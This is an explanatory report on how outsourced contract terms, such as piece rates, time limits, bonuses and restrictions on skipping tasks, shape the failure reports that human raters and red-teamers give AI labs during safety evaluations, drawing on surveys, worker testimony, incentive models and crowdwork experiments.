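# Outsourced labor contracts and the quality of AI safety evaluations

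## How safety evaluation is bought and who does it

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for harmful, false or dangerous output. The companies that build the models (labs) test them before and after release, and the results influence what they fix and whether they launch a model. Software does a growing share of this work, and people do the rest. Many of these people work for a vendor rather than the lab. A vendor employs or contracts evaluators and supplies them to labs.

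The lab buys judgment from the vendor, and its quality is hard to inspect. A lab can count the labels it receives, but it cannot easily see whether a worker read the whole answer, or saw a problem and let it go. The contract sets how workers earn money, how fast they must work, who checks their work, and whom they may tell about it. These terms might change what workers report about a model's failures, and therefore what the lab believes about its product.

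Public data do not show how large this workforce is. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews, puts it at probably tens of thousands. A union co-wrote the survey and found respondents through social media and worker networks, so its percentages may not hold for the industry. The survey is more useful on how companies arrange the work. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports that the Dutch nonprofit SOMO counted at least 30 data-work suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 of them serving Amazon. Those suppliers also collect and label training data, so safety evaluation is only part of their business.

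### The tasks

In the simplest task, rating, a person reads a prompt and the model's answer and marks whether the answer breaks a set of written guidelines. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) says the company had people evaluate its open Gemma models' responses to prompts about subjects such as harassment, hate speech and child sexual abuse.

In a comparison task, the worker sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. Labs use these choices to train models as well as to test them. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he works in the same format, ranking the results that two versions of the search algorithm return for one query. Other workers in that study complained that they could not give the nuanced feedback that might improve the tool. The format is particularly weak for safety evaluation because a worker who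 picks the better of two dangerous answers cannot record that both are dangerous unless the form has a place to write it.

A red-teamer deliberately tries to make the model misbehave and records what happens, without a fixed list of items to work through. The worker might pose as a harasser or a trafficker, invent a plan such a person would follow, try it on the model and judge the result. Google distinguishes its standard evaluations, which mostly cover known risks, from red-teaming, which also covers unknown ones.

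The newest task is checking automated graders, which are models that label another model's answers, for example as safe or unsafe. People label a sample of the same answers by hand, and the lab compares the two sets of labels to estimate how often the grader errs.

Labs keep some of this work in-house. Google's own Content Adversarial Red Team ran over 350 exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026). But contract workers in the AWU-CWA survey also do red-teaming, and Dias notes that companies usually do not disclose which suppliers they use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a given safety result depends on contract labor.

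### Red-teaming as a job

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, argue that researchers have treated red-teaming as a technique and neglected it as labor. The four researchers work at Microsoft Research and say that their essay does not rest on a particular empirical study. They argue that a red team's findings depend on who is on the team and on what terms they work, so social scientists should study those terms alongside the engineering.

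AI companies have used employees, outside experts, volunteers and vendors' workers to evaluate the safety of their models. Employees have job security and know how the models work, but may be unable to refuse an assignment or raise a concern in public. Outside experts bring knowledge that the company lacks, sometimes in return for prestige or free use of the product. Volunteers bring variety. More than 2,000 people attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. But volunteers need the company's permission to test, and they depend on its goodwill to act on what they find. Vendors' workers have the weakest protections. In an early project, which Anthropic described in 2022, the lab told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". The same people assessed whether the responses were harmful, so one person's idea of harm determined both what they looked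 for and how they judged it.

The essay mainly compares red-teaming to content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Both deal with nearly the same harms. Platforms, like AI labs, first turned to their own engineers, who often underestimated harms to women and to ethnic and sexual minorities. The platforms then moved the work to contingent workers, out of public view, and moderators later sued over the psychological damage. Gillespie and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat this unless someone studies the work early. They also describe a hazard specific to red-teamers, who must think up the abuse themselves and may feel guilty about it.

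The analogy between content moderation and red-teaming holds well for who does the work and how it harms them. It holds less well for how the work can be checked, and this difference strengthens the essay's case. A second moderator can review any decision because the posts already exist, but when a red-teamer gives up an hour early, there is no record of the failure they would have found in that hour.

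The essay argues that automation tends to hide the remaining human work without ending it, in answer to the objection that machines will soon take over the job. Automation has since advanced a long way. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It also used expert humans and external testers. So far, automation has supplemented human testers more than it has replaced them.

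### The path of a failure report

Suppose a lab wants to know how often a new chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who mention self-harm. It writes a policy, collects 10,000 of the chatbot's answers and sends them to a vendor with guidelines and a price. The vendor may use its own raters or pass the job to staffing firms. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Hitachi, does both in its work for Google. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found some workers on GlobalLogic's payroll and others with at least seven subcontractors. The rater who opens a task in a browser may not know whose chatbot it is, since projects often carry only a nickname.

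After the rater assigns a label, a reviewer at the vendor may check it. The vendor then delivers the batch to the lab, where staff add up the results, and some of what they learn goes into the document the lab publishes at launch. A failure report, which records that the model did something it should not have done, can be lost at any of five points in this process.

A rater who lacks medical knowledge or is working against a time limit can easily miss a wrong dose in a fluent, kindly answer. In the AWU-CWA survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

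A rater may notice a problem but not report it, perhaps because the form has no field for it or because explaining it takes ten minutes of unpaid work.

A rater who reports a problem may be overruled. If three raters label each answer and the majority decides, the final label won't reflect a problem that only one of them saw.

A report may be accepted but not passed on. A vendor hired to deliver scores leaves out the odd case that fits no category. Even in-house findings get condensed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card (a public summary of a model's testing and limits), says that specialist red teams outside the development group feed "high-level findings" back to the model team.

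Finally, the lab may receive the report but not publish it. The same card covers the human red-teaming in a short paragraph that mentions no individual failure and reports "no egregious concerns." Gillespie and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many problems companies have fixed after red-teamers found them.

Evidence on how often each of these losses happens in live safety work comes mostly from testimony and surveys. The effect of such losses on a lab's figures can at least be calculated.

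### The measured failure rate

Two quantities describe how well a group of evaluators works. The detection rate is the share of real failures that they report. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that they report as failures. If raters notice three failures in four, and file a report on four in five of those, their detection rate is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. The rate that the lab sees is then

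measured failure rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Take a chatbot that fails in 2% of its answers, and raters with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0169, or about 1.7%. For 10,000 answers the counts are these:

| | Reported as failures | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 120 | 80 | 200 |
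| Acceptable answers | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| Total | 169 | 9,831 | 10,000 |

A reported failure rate of 1.7% is close to a true rate of 2%, but the lab has still missed 80 of 200 failures, and 29% of the reports it received are wrong. The 49 false alarms offset some of the missed failures in the total, but they don't help an engineer fix the model.

The total is also a poor guide to whether the work is getting worse. If a new contract rushes the raters, so that detection falls to 50% and false alarms rise to 0.7%, the measured rate is still 1.69%, even though the raters now miss 100 failures instead of 80.

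Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect screening tests. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that solves the formula for the true rate. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. With the figures above, (0.0169 − 0.005) ÷ (0.6 − 0.005) gives back 2%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to automated graders and show that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above it. At that point, false alarms and missed failures cancel out. For the raters in the example, the crossing point is about 1.2%, so they would report the correct total for a chatbot with that failure rate even though they miss two failures in every five.

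To make the correction, someone has to supply the raters' detection rate and false alarm rate. If a lab believed its raters caught 90% of failures when they actually caught 60%, it would correct a measured failure rate of 1.7% to 1.3%, which is further from the true rate.

### Automated graders and the labels behind them

The safety scores in Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3.8 Flash come from automated evaluations. In one of them, policy violations across languages were 5.4 percentage points higher than for the previous model. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Reviewing only flagged answers can remove false positives, but it cannot catch harmful answers that the automated grader missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of responses that do not violate OpenAI's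 policies, on deliberately hard prompts drawn from real use. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across cards because its policies and graders change over time.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a grader's judgments with those of two human safety experts on 270 responses. The grader agreed with the experts on 234, missed 26 harmful responses, mostly subtle ones, and raised 10 false alarms. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that figure divides the misses by all 270 responses. The published percentages imply about 195 real violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them. It also wrongly flagged about 13% of the roughly 75 acceptable responses. Because most of the sample was harmful, the grader's total count of violations was too low. On a chatbot that fails 2% of the time, however, a grader with the same error rates would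 report a failure rate of nearly 15%.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a more favorable result for automated graders. Three people and two automated graders labeled 80 examples, and the graders agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. This is a fair argument for using graders where a lab would otherwise use one ordinary rater. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because a grader and a rater also agree when both miss the same subtle harm.

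High overall accuracy can also mislead. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are bad, a grader that passes every answer will be right 98% of the time and catch none of the bad ones. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem with multiple-choice questions, where the true answers are known. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when grading GPT-5.5, but measuring its error rates well enough to correct for them would have taken about four times as many human labels as having people check the answers directly. Only 6 of 56 model pairings on that test saved any human labels.

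Many labs and researchers skip the correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says most existing pipelines either treat the grader's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb. Those who do correct it depend on human labels, and Lee and colleagues assume in their main analysis that these labels are true. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a different correction but says it "inherits limitations in the human preference labels."

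The 10,000 answers in the table show how the raters' errors carry over to a grader. A perfect grader would flag all 200 real failures and nothing else. If the lab tested it against the raters' labels, its detection rate would appear to be only 71%, because it would flag 120 of the 169 answers that the raters reported as failures. The 80 failures that the raters missed would count as false alarms. If the lab then applied the Rogan and Gladen correction with these error rates, it would change the grader's correct failure rate of 2% to the raters' mistaken rate of 1.7%. If the lab adjusted the grader to match the labels, it would train the grader to pass answers like those 80 from every later model.

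According to Choi and colleagues, a lab can also correct for human labeling errors if it knows the error rates, given some further assumptions. If it doesn't know them, one label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true rate, however many answers people label. The lab then needs repeated labels or expert adjudication, and Choi and colleagues would include that expense in the price of a human label.

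## Pay by the task and pay by the hour

Raters may miss failures, or notice them and not report them, partly because of how they are paid. Under a piece rate, a worker earns a fixed sum for each task, however long it takes. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, works this way. Under hourly pay, a worker earns the same amount each hour, however many tasks they finish. An employer can add a performance bonus to either, paying extra for work that meets a stated standard, such as eight correct answers in ten.

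Paying safety raters by the task can discourage them from reporting failures. Buyers tend to pay this way because it is much easier to count finished tasks than to check how carefully they were done. A rater who marks an answer "no problem" can move on at once, but one who marks a failure may have to name the broken rule, quote the offending passage and explain the harm. If the failure takes longer and pays the same, the rater loses money by reporting it. Some raters will then read less closely, and others will let through problems they have noticed.

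Most of this follows from arithmetic and applies wherever a report takes extra unpaid time. Whether the loss changes how raters behave, and by how much, is an empirical question.

### What a report costs the rater

Suppose a task pays $1, a "no problem" label takes 3 minutes and a documented failure takes 9. A rater who finds nothing wrong earns $20 an hour, while one who documents a failure in every task earns $6.67. Each report takes six extra minutes, in which the rater could have earned $2.

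The more often the model fails, the more pay a rater loses over a shift by reporting the failures. If 2% of answers are failures and the rater reports all of them, the average task takes 3.12 minutes and the rater earns $19.23 an hour, only 4% less than someone who reports nothing. If 30% are failures, which is possible when a lab uses deliberately hard prompts, a rater who reports them all earns $12.50 an hour.

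A $2 bonus for each documented failure would restore parity at $20 an hour, because nine minutes of work would then earn $3. However, it would also reward invented failures.

The lab could use a penalty instead. Say it rechecks 5% of tasks and fines the rater for any failure that the rater let through. Skipping a report saves the rater $2 for certain and brings a 1-in-20 risk of the fine, so the fine deters skipping only if

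0.05 × fine ≥ $2, or fine ≥ $40

A $40 fine is two hours' earnings for one missed failure on a $1 task. If the checkers recognize only three in four failures, the fine has to be $53. Few vendors could collect that much, but a vendor can dismiss the worker, which may cost the worker much more than $40.

Both remedies target raters who have already noticed a failure, and they do very little to encourage close reading. Suppose an extra minute on each answer would raise a rater's chance of noticing a failure from 75% to 95%. At a 2% failure rate, the rater would notice one more failure in every 250 answers. With both the $2 bonus and the $40 fine in place, noticing that failure leaves the rater $2 better off on average, or less than a cent per answer, while the extra minute on each answer costs 33 cents in lost earnings.

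### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general form of the argument that incentive pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder under such a plan, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

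In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two activities. For a rater these could be output (t₁) and care (t₂). The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The employer can measure only output, with some random error, and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured output. A pure piece rate is a high α with no fixed sum, and an hourly wage is α = 0. When the worker puts some effort into both activities, the best α for the two parties together is

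α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more output, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. Double subscripts mark second derivatives of the worker's cost, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care that the worker gives up for each extra unit of effort on output. Care earns nothing, so the worker supplies it only up to the point where a little more would begin to be a burden. Extra effort on output tires the worker and brings that point nearer. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra output minus the value of the care it displaces. The denominator allows for the risk the worker bears when pay depends on a noisy measure. A count of finished labels has practically no noise, so for a rater σ² is close to zero, the denominator is 1, and

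α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Suppose an extra unit of effort on output is worth $1 to the lab but displaces half a unit of care. If a unit of care is worth $1.50, the best rate per task is 25 cents. If care is worth $2, the best rate is zero. Above $2, the best rate is negative, meaning the lab would do better to pay less as the number of completed tasks rose.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who divides a single stock of effort between two activities, only one of which is measured. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage and nothing for measured output, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. With any positive α, the worker puts all effort into the activity that pays, and the employer gets nothing of value. On a fixed wage, the worker is willing to divide the effort however the employer asks.

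A safety label from someone who did not read the answer is nearly worthless, so the result seems to fit rating well. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof relies on the explicit assumption that a worker will do a reasonable amount of work without any reward for it, because people may enjoy work up to some limit. That limit may be low for a rater on a fixed wage who reads graphic abuse all day.

The result also assumes that the employer can't measure quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers rarely use piece rates, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully. A lab that can check its raters' work well has much less reason to avoid paying by the task.

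They also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A lab could pay raters a piece rate and have them flag suspicious answers with one click, then pay other people by the hour to investigate and write the reports. Flagging would then take the rater almost no time. The lab could not separate careful reading from labeling this way, because the same person has to do both.

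### Evidence on piece rates

The best tests of these ideas come from other kinds of work, where researchers knew the right answers or could see the faults. None of the studies below used safety labels.

Safelite Glass, a US company that installs car windshields, moved its installers from hourly pay to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied 19 months of company records covering 3,707 installers. Under the new plan, they earned about $20 for each window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Output per worker rose by 36%. The same installer fitted about 20% more windows than before, and the rest of the gain came from changes in who joined and who left. In the version published in 2000, the total gain is 44%. Safelite did not assign the plan at random, but Lazear could compare the same people before and after the switch, and an effect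 this large is hard to attribute to anything other than the piece rates.

Safelite also discouraged careless work by making an installer whose windshield broke replace it unpaid and buy the new glass. In another arrangement, a random colleague in the same shop did the repair, also unpaid, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs. Both methods work because a badly fitted windshield soon breaks and the company knows who fitted it. But when a rater passes a dangerous answer, the record looks the same as a correct "no problem" label. Safelite's experience is therefore good evidence that piece rates increase output, but not that they are safe for work whose faults stay hidden. Lazear concludes only that the method of pay matters, and suggests that firms that keep hourly wages may do so partly because they get better quality.

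A closer parallel to failure reports comes from astronomy. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, and volunteers in a project called Planet Hunters look for these dips in graphs of the star's brightness. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave this task to workers on Mechanical Turk. They used 250 graphs with simulated dips and 750 without, so they knew the correct answers. Most graphs contained nothing to report, as in safety rating, and some dips were hard to tell from noise. The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to different payment methods and set the rates so that hourly earnings would be roughly equal across them. Pay did not depend on accuracy.

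| | Paid per graph (3.31 cents) | Paid per minute (8 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per graph | 21 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Detection rate | 45.4% | 49.7% |
| Share of marks that were correct | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 |

The workers paid by the task were much faster, but they missed more dips and marked more places where there was no dip. Their detection rate was particularly low on the hardest graphs, which matters for safety work because labs most need people for the subtle cases. The overall difference in detection was modest, however. At 4.3 percentage points, it would mean about nine more missed failures out of 200.

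The experiment supports only part of the case against piece rates. Workers paid by the piece drew slightly more marks per graph than workers paid by the minute (1.38 against 1.35), so they do not seem to have held back marks to save time. They lost accuracy because they looked less carefully. But drawing a box around a dip takes seconds, and Mao and colleagues did not test what happens when reporting a problem takes three times as long as labeling an item clean.

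The two schemes also differed in cost: at these rates, a graph cost 3.3 cents under the piece rate and about 4.6 cents under per-minute pay. A buyer paying the piece rate could use the difference to show 40% of the graphs to a second worker. If the two workers' misses were independent, and the buyer accepted a mark from either, the detection rate would rise to about 55%, higher than under per-minute pay. In practice, two hurried people are likely to miss many of the same hard cases, and the buyer would get false alarms from both. Even so, a lab that changes how it pays should compare the result with what it would get by spending the same money on second reviews.

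Workers paid by the minute were inactive for 15% of their time, compared with 10% for those paid by the task, even though the researchers ended a session after three minutes without activity. Money was not the only influence on either group, since many workers said they quit because they doubted the quality of their work or feared that the researchers would reject it.

Mason and Watts compared methods of pay on Mechanical Turk in 2009. One task used pictures from traffic cameras, The Penn Gazette reported. When Mason and Watts raised the pay per task, people did more tasks but did them no better. The researchers attributed this to anchoring, saying that workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others.

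The method of payment did make a difference. A "quota", which Mao and colleagues use to mean paying workers only after they complete a bundle of tasks, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. This suggests that a vendor might get better work by paying for a batch of answers than for each one. But a batch of 20 labels looks complete whether or not the rater read the answers, so the vendor would still need a way to tell careful batches from careless ones.

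### Evidence on bonuses and higher pay

Proofreading resembles safety rating in that the worker reads a text and writes down each fault. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, planted 20 spelling errors in articles of 500 to 700 words and had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers look for them. For each error, the worker had to enter the line number, the misspelling and the correction. The job paid everyone 50 cents. Some workers learned after accepting it that they would get another $1 whatever they did. Others could earn the $1 by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found.

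Workers who could earn the bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those with no bonus, which raised the share of errors detected by 6.5 percentage points. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

It is odd that unconditional money should improve the work at all. Ho and colleagues explain it by the fear of rejection, since a Mechanical Turk client can refuse to pay for work it considers poor. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

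U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about how good the work must be to earn each payment. If workers think that careless work may earn them nothing, they have more to lose when the pay is higher, and they take more care.

The researchers tested this by promising some workers their pay if they found just one error, which was always near the top of the article. Among workers with no bonus, the promise reduced the number of errors found by 1.5. This suggests that a fixed wage may not produce careful work by itself. Although guaranteed pay removes the reason to hurry, it can also remove a reason to look for errors.

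Fear of rejection is less likely to help with safety labels. It works when the worker believes the client can recognize poor work. In the model, Pr(base | q) has to rise with q. A rater who thinks nobody will discover a missed failure has no such reason to take care, and may worry more about reporting a failure, because a reviewer will read the report.

In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues varied the size of the bonus and the standard for earning it. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, while each additional dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more errors. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the errors that others found had similar effects, but requiring 100% did not clearly help, perhaps because some people gave up.

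Workers found 1.9 fewer errors when the standard was five errors than when it was 25% of the errors, although 25% of the 20 errors is also five. They did not stop reading earlier. They may have read less closely, or seen errors and not entered them. If they saw errors and didn't enter them, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to a rater who notices a failure and doesn't report it. Ho and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and suggest that workers under the 25% standard may have thought they needed more than five.

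Bonuses improved performance when workers had to spot small differences between pairs of pictures, but had no clear effect on copying out handwriting or transcribing heavily accented speech. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more errors, 0.42 more for each additional minute, and those who spent longer on the picture task also did better. Workers who took longer on the handwriting and speech tasks did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus can help only where more effort produces better work.

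Safety rating probably includes both kinds of task. A rater can find a dangerous instruction buried in a long answer by reading more patiently, but someone without medical training won't recognize a wrong dose however long they spend on it. Ho and colleagues propose a cheap test that a lab could run before it redesigns its contracts. The lab would pay a small group of raters a flat rate, give them answers with known failures, and see whether those who take longer find more of them.

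In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that every group in that study was offered a bonus of at least four times the base pay, so all the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. Yin, Chen and Sun also found that when the bonus changed between two similar tasks, work improved after an increase and got worse after a cut. A vendor that lowers its rates partway through a project may therefore get worse work than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

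*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) compared a bonus with better instructions. In the experiment, 307 people labeled 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get in without meeting a barrier. One group received precise rules about steps, thresholds and handrails, another received incomplete rules, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could earn £3 on top of a base payment of £4.50 if 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. The "higher pay" in the paper's subtitle refers to this accuracy bonus, not a higher base rate.

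People given precise rules labeled 85.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 74.9% for people given the vague standard. The bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, and people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each photograph. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with precise rules. This makes sense, since extra effort doesn't help much if people don't know what to look for.

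The errors were uneven in a way that matters for safety, because people were much more likely to pass an entrance that had a barrier than to reject one that had none. Counting a barrier as a failure, people detected 60% of failures under the vague standard and 76% under precise rules. That 16-point gain is much larger than any effect in the pay experiments. It somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, though, because Laux and colleagues also used them to decide which answers were correct. Their defense is that the rules came from German building codes and that people who had them still made mistakes. The comparison is still useful for a lab with a settled policy, since that policy also defines the right answer, but a lab that wants raters to notice harms that its policy doesn't mention cannot expect the same gain from more precise rules.

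### Chatbots and paid tasks

Workers paid by the task can also raise their hourly earnings by giving tasks to a chatbot. The evidence comes from freelancers, who do a much wider range of work than raters. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 people who find work through online platforms and surveyed another 100. About 79% of the freelancers said they used AI in their work. This figure can't be used as an estimate for raters, because their clients may forbid chatbots or watch their screens.

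The freelancers' reasons may generalize better than the percentage. Clients often gave no clear instructions about AI, so workers guessed from the terms of the job. They took large orders with short deadlines and low pay as permission. One worker said that a client who wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday had given "a clear green light for AI." Workers most often disclosed their AI use only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually recognize it anyway, but the 145 clients in a separate survey rated their confidence in recognizing it at only 3.1 out of 5 on average. The platforms gave clients no tools for detecting it.

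If a chatbot cut the extra time a rater needs to report a failure from six minutes to one, the report would cost the rater 33 cents instead of $2, and a rater who noticed a problem would have less reason to ignore it. The danger is that raters would let the chatbot decide whether there is a problem. The lab would then pay for a human judgment and receive an automated one under a worker's name. If the lab used those labels to check an automated grader, it would only be comparing one model with another.

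## Time limits, quotas and the option to skip a task

A rater paid by the hour earns as much for spending nine minutes documenting a failure as for passing three clean answers in the same time. A vendor can undo this by controlling how workers spend their time in several ways, and an hourly worker may face all of them.

An average estimated time (AET) is the number of minutes a client or vendor allots to a task and uses to assess the worker. Unlike a piece rate, it does not set the pay for a task. A worker who repeatedly exceeds it may lose the project, even if the hourly wage stays the same.

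A daily quota is a minimum number of tasks. Hourly workers gain nothing by hurrying once they have met it, whereas workers on a piece rate earn more for every extra task.

Some tasks also expire when a timer runs out, and the worker can no longer submit them. A slow worker on a piece rate still collects the fee eventually, but a worker whose task expires may get nothing for the time already spent. Salomons (2026), who took an online job training AI after a career in government, recalls in *digital boss* tools that timed out and gave his work to someone else if he exceeded the expected time. He calls time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive", having often told his government staff to double- and triple-check their work.

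The skip option, which some vendors call a release, lets a worker return a task without rating it. Workers paid per task lose the fee when they skip. Hourly workers lose nothing directly, so a vendor that wants them to skip less has to count skips or forbid them.

### The choice at the deadline

Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and has five minutes to judge an answer that takes ten minutes to check properly. After five minutes, the rater can submit a label based on what they have read so far, keep working, or skip the task.

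Submitting earns $1.25 and keeps the rater on schedule, even if the label is wrong.

How much pay a worker loses by continuing past a time limit depends on the contract. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that spending ten minutes on a video with a five-minute allotment would earn five minutes' pay, and that some videos ran for three hours. Taking twice the allotted time would cut the wage of the rater in the example to $7.50 an hour. A former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described tasks that paid nothing if the worker exceeded a one-hour maximum, and red-teaming tasks that could expire before the worker got the model to fail.

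Skipping protects the rater's average time. But the minutes spent reading may go unpaid, and too many skips may count against the rater.

A shallow rating is usually the safest choice for the worker unless someone checks the labels. A hurried rater could flag an answer on suspicion, but may not have time to write an explanation if the form requires one.

When a vendor pays only up to the AET, the hourly worker's pay for a task becomes

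pay = hourly wage × (time taken or AET, whichever is shorter)

Workers on these terms have less reason to hurry than under a piece rate, because finishing early does not raise their hourly earnings, but they have just as much reason not to exceed the AET. If the vendor pays for the full five minutes even when the rater finishes in three, the AET is in effect a piece rate of $1.25 a task.

The effect of an AET also depends on whether the vendor applies it to each task or to the rater's average. In the earlier example, where a clean answer took three minutes and a documented failure nine, the average at a 2% failure rate was 3.12 minutes. If the vendor sets the AET at that average and caps pay task by task, a rater on $15 an hour gets 78 cents for a failure report that would otherwise earn $2.25. If the vendor looks only at the average, the same rater is on target and loses nothing. But on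 a set of hard prompts where 30% of the answers are failures, a rater who documents them all will average 4.8 minutes, 54% over the AET, and appear too slow, while a rater who reports none of them will be slightly ahead of schedule.

### Deadlines for Google's raters

In 2023 Bloomberg reported that hourly contract workers rating Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, they could rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and their guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example from the training documents, workers had to assess Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Bloomberg interviewed six contract workers, but the three-minute deadline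 came from documents rather than anyone's memory, as an extract on OSNews shows.

The deadline and the guidelines were at least consistent, since Google was asking for a quick impression. Buying quick impressions is reasonable if the people who use the ratings know that nobody has checked details such as the dose.

Ed Stackhouse, who had rated for Google for ten years, said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023) that raters often had two or three minutes for tasks that took ten minutes to verify. He said an automated system could lock the account of a rater who took too long, leaving them without paid work until someone dealt with it days or weeks later. Raters could release a task if the time was too short, but too many releases could also lead to a lockout. Stackhouse was campaigning on the issue as a union member. He had helped write a letter to Congress, and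 he and some colleagues had lost their jobs and won them back.

Stackhouse earned $14.50 an hour. At that wage, a week's lockout would cost about $420 for someone working 29 paid hours a week, the median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. That is more than ten times the $40 fine that would have been enough to make the rater in the earlier example report a failure they had noticed. But Stackhouse said raters were locked out for working slowly or skipping tasks.

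In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the article. One rater said her time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15 about six months after she started. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Rachael Sawyer, who flagged violent and sexually explicit material from Gemini, had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. Managers first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done." GlobalLogic declined to comment.

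These limits are longer than the three-minute limit of 2023, but the tasks may have been longer too, so the figures do not show whether the pressure eased. The rater whose timer was halved gives better evidence, because she could compare the same job before and after. She said the change made her question the quality of her work. The Guardian did not have her labels from the two periods, which would have shown whether its quality had fallen.

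Deadlines can also change how raters check facts. In a More Perfect Union interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Andrew Lauzon, another GlobalLogic rater, said he was instructed to ask Gemini when he did not know something, because the company did not want him to spend an hour on research. A rater who does this while judging Gemini will not catch an error that the model repeats.

### The rule against skipping

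In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had restricted the skip option for GlobalLogic's raters. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new guidelines: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

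Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialized cardiology question assigned to a rater with no scientific background. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone with more expertise.

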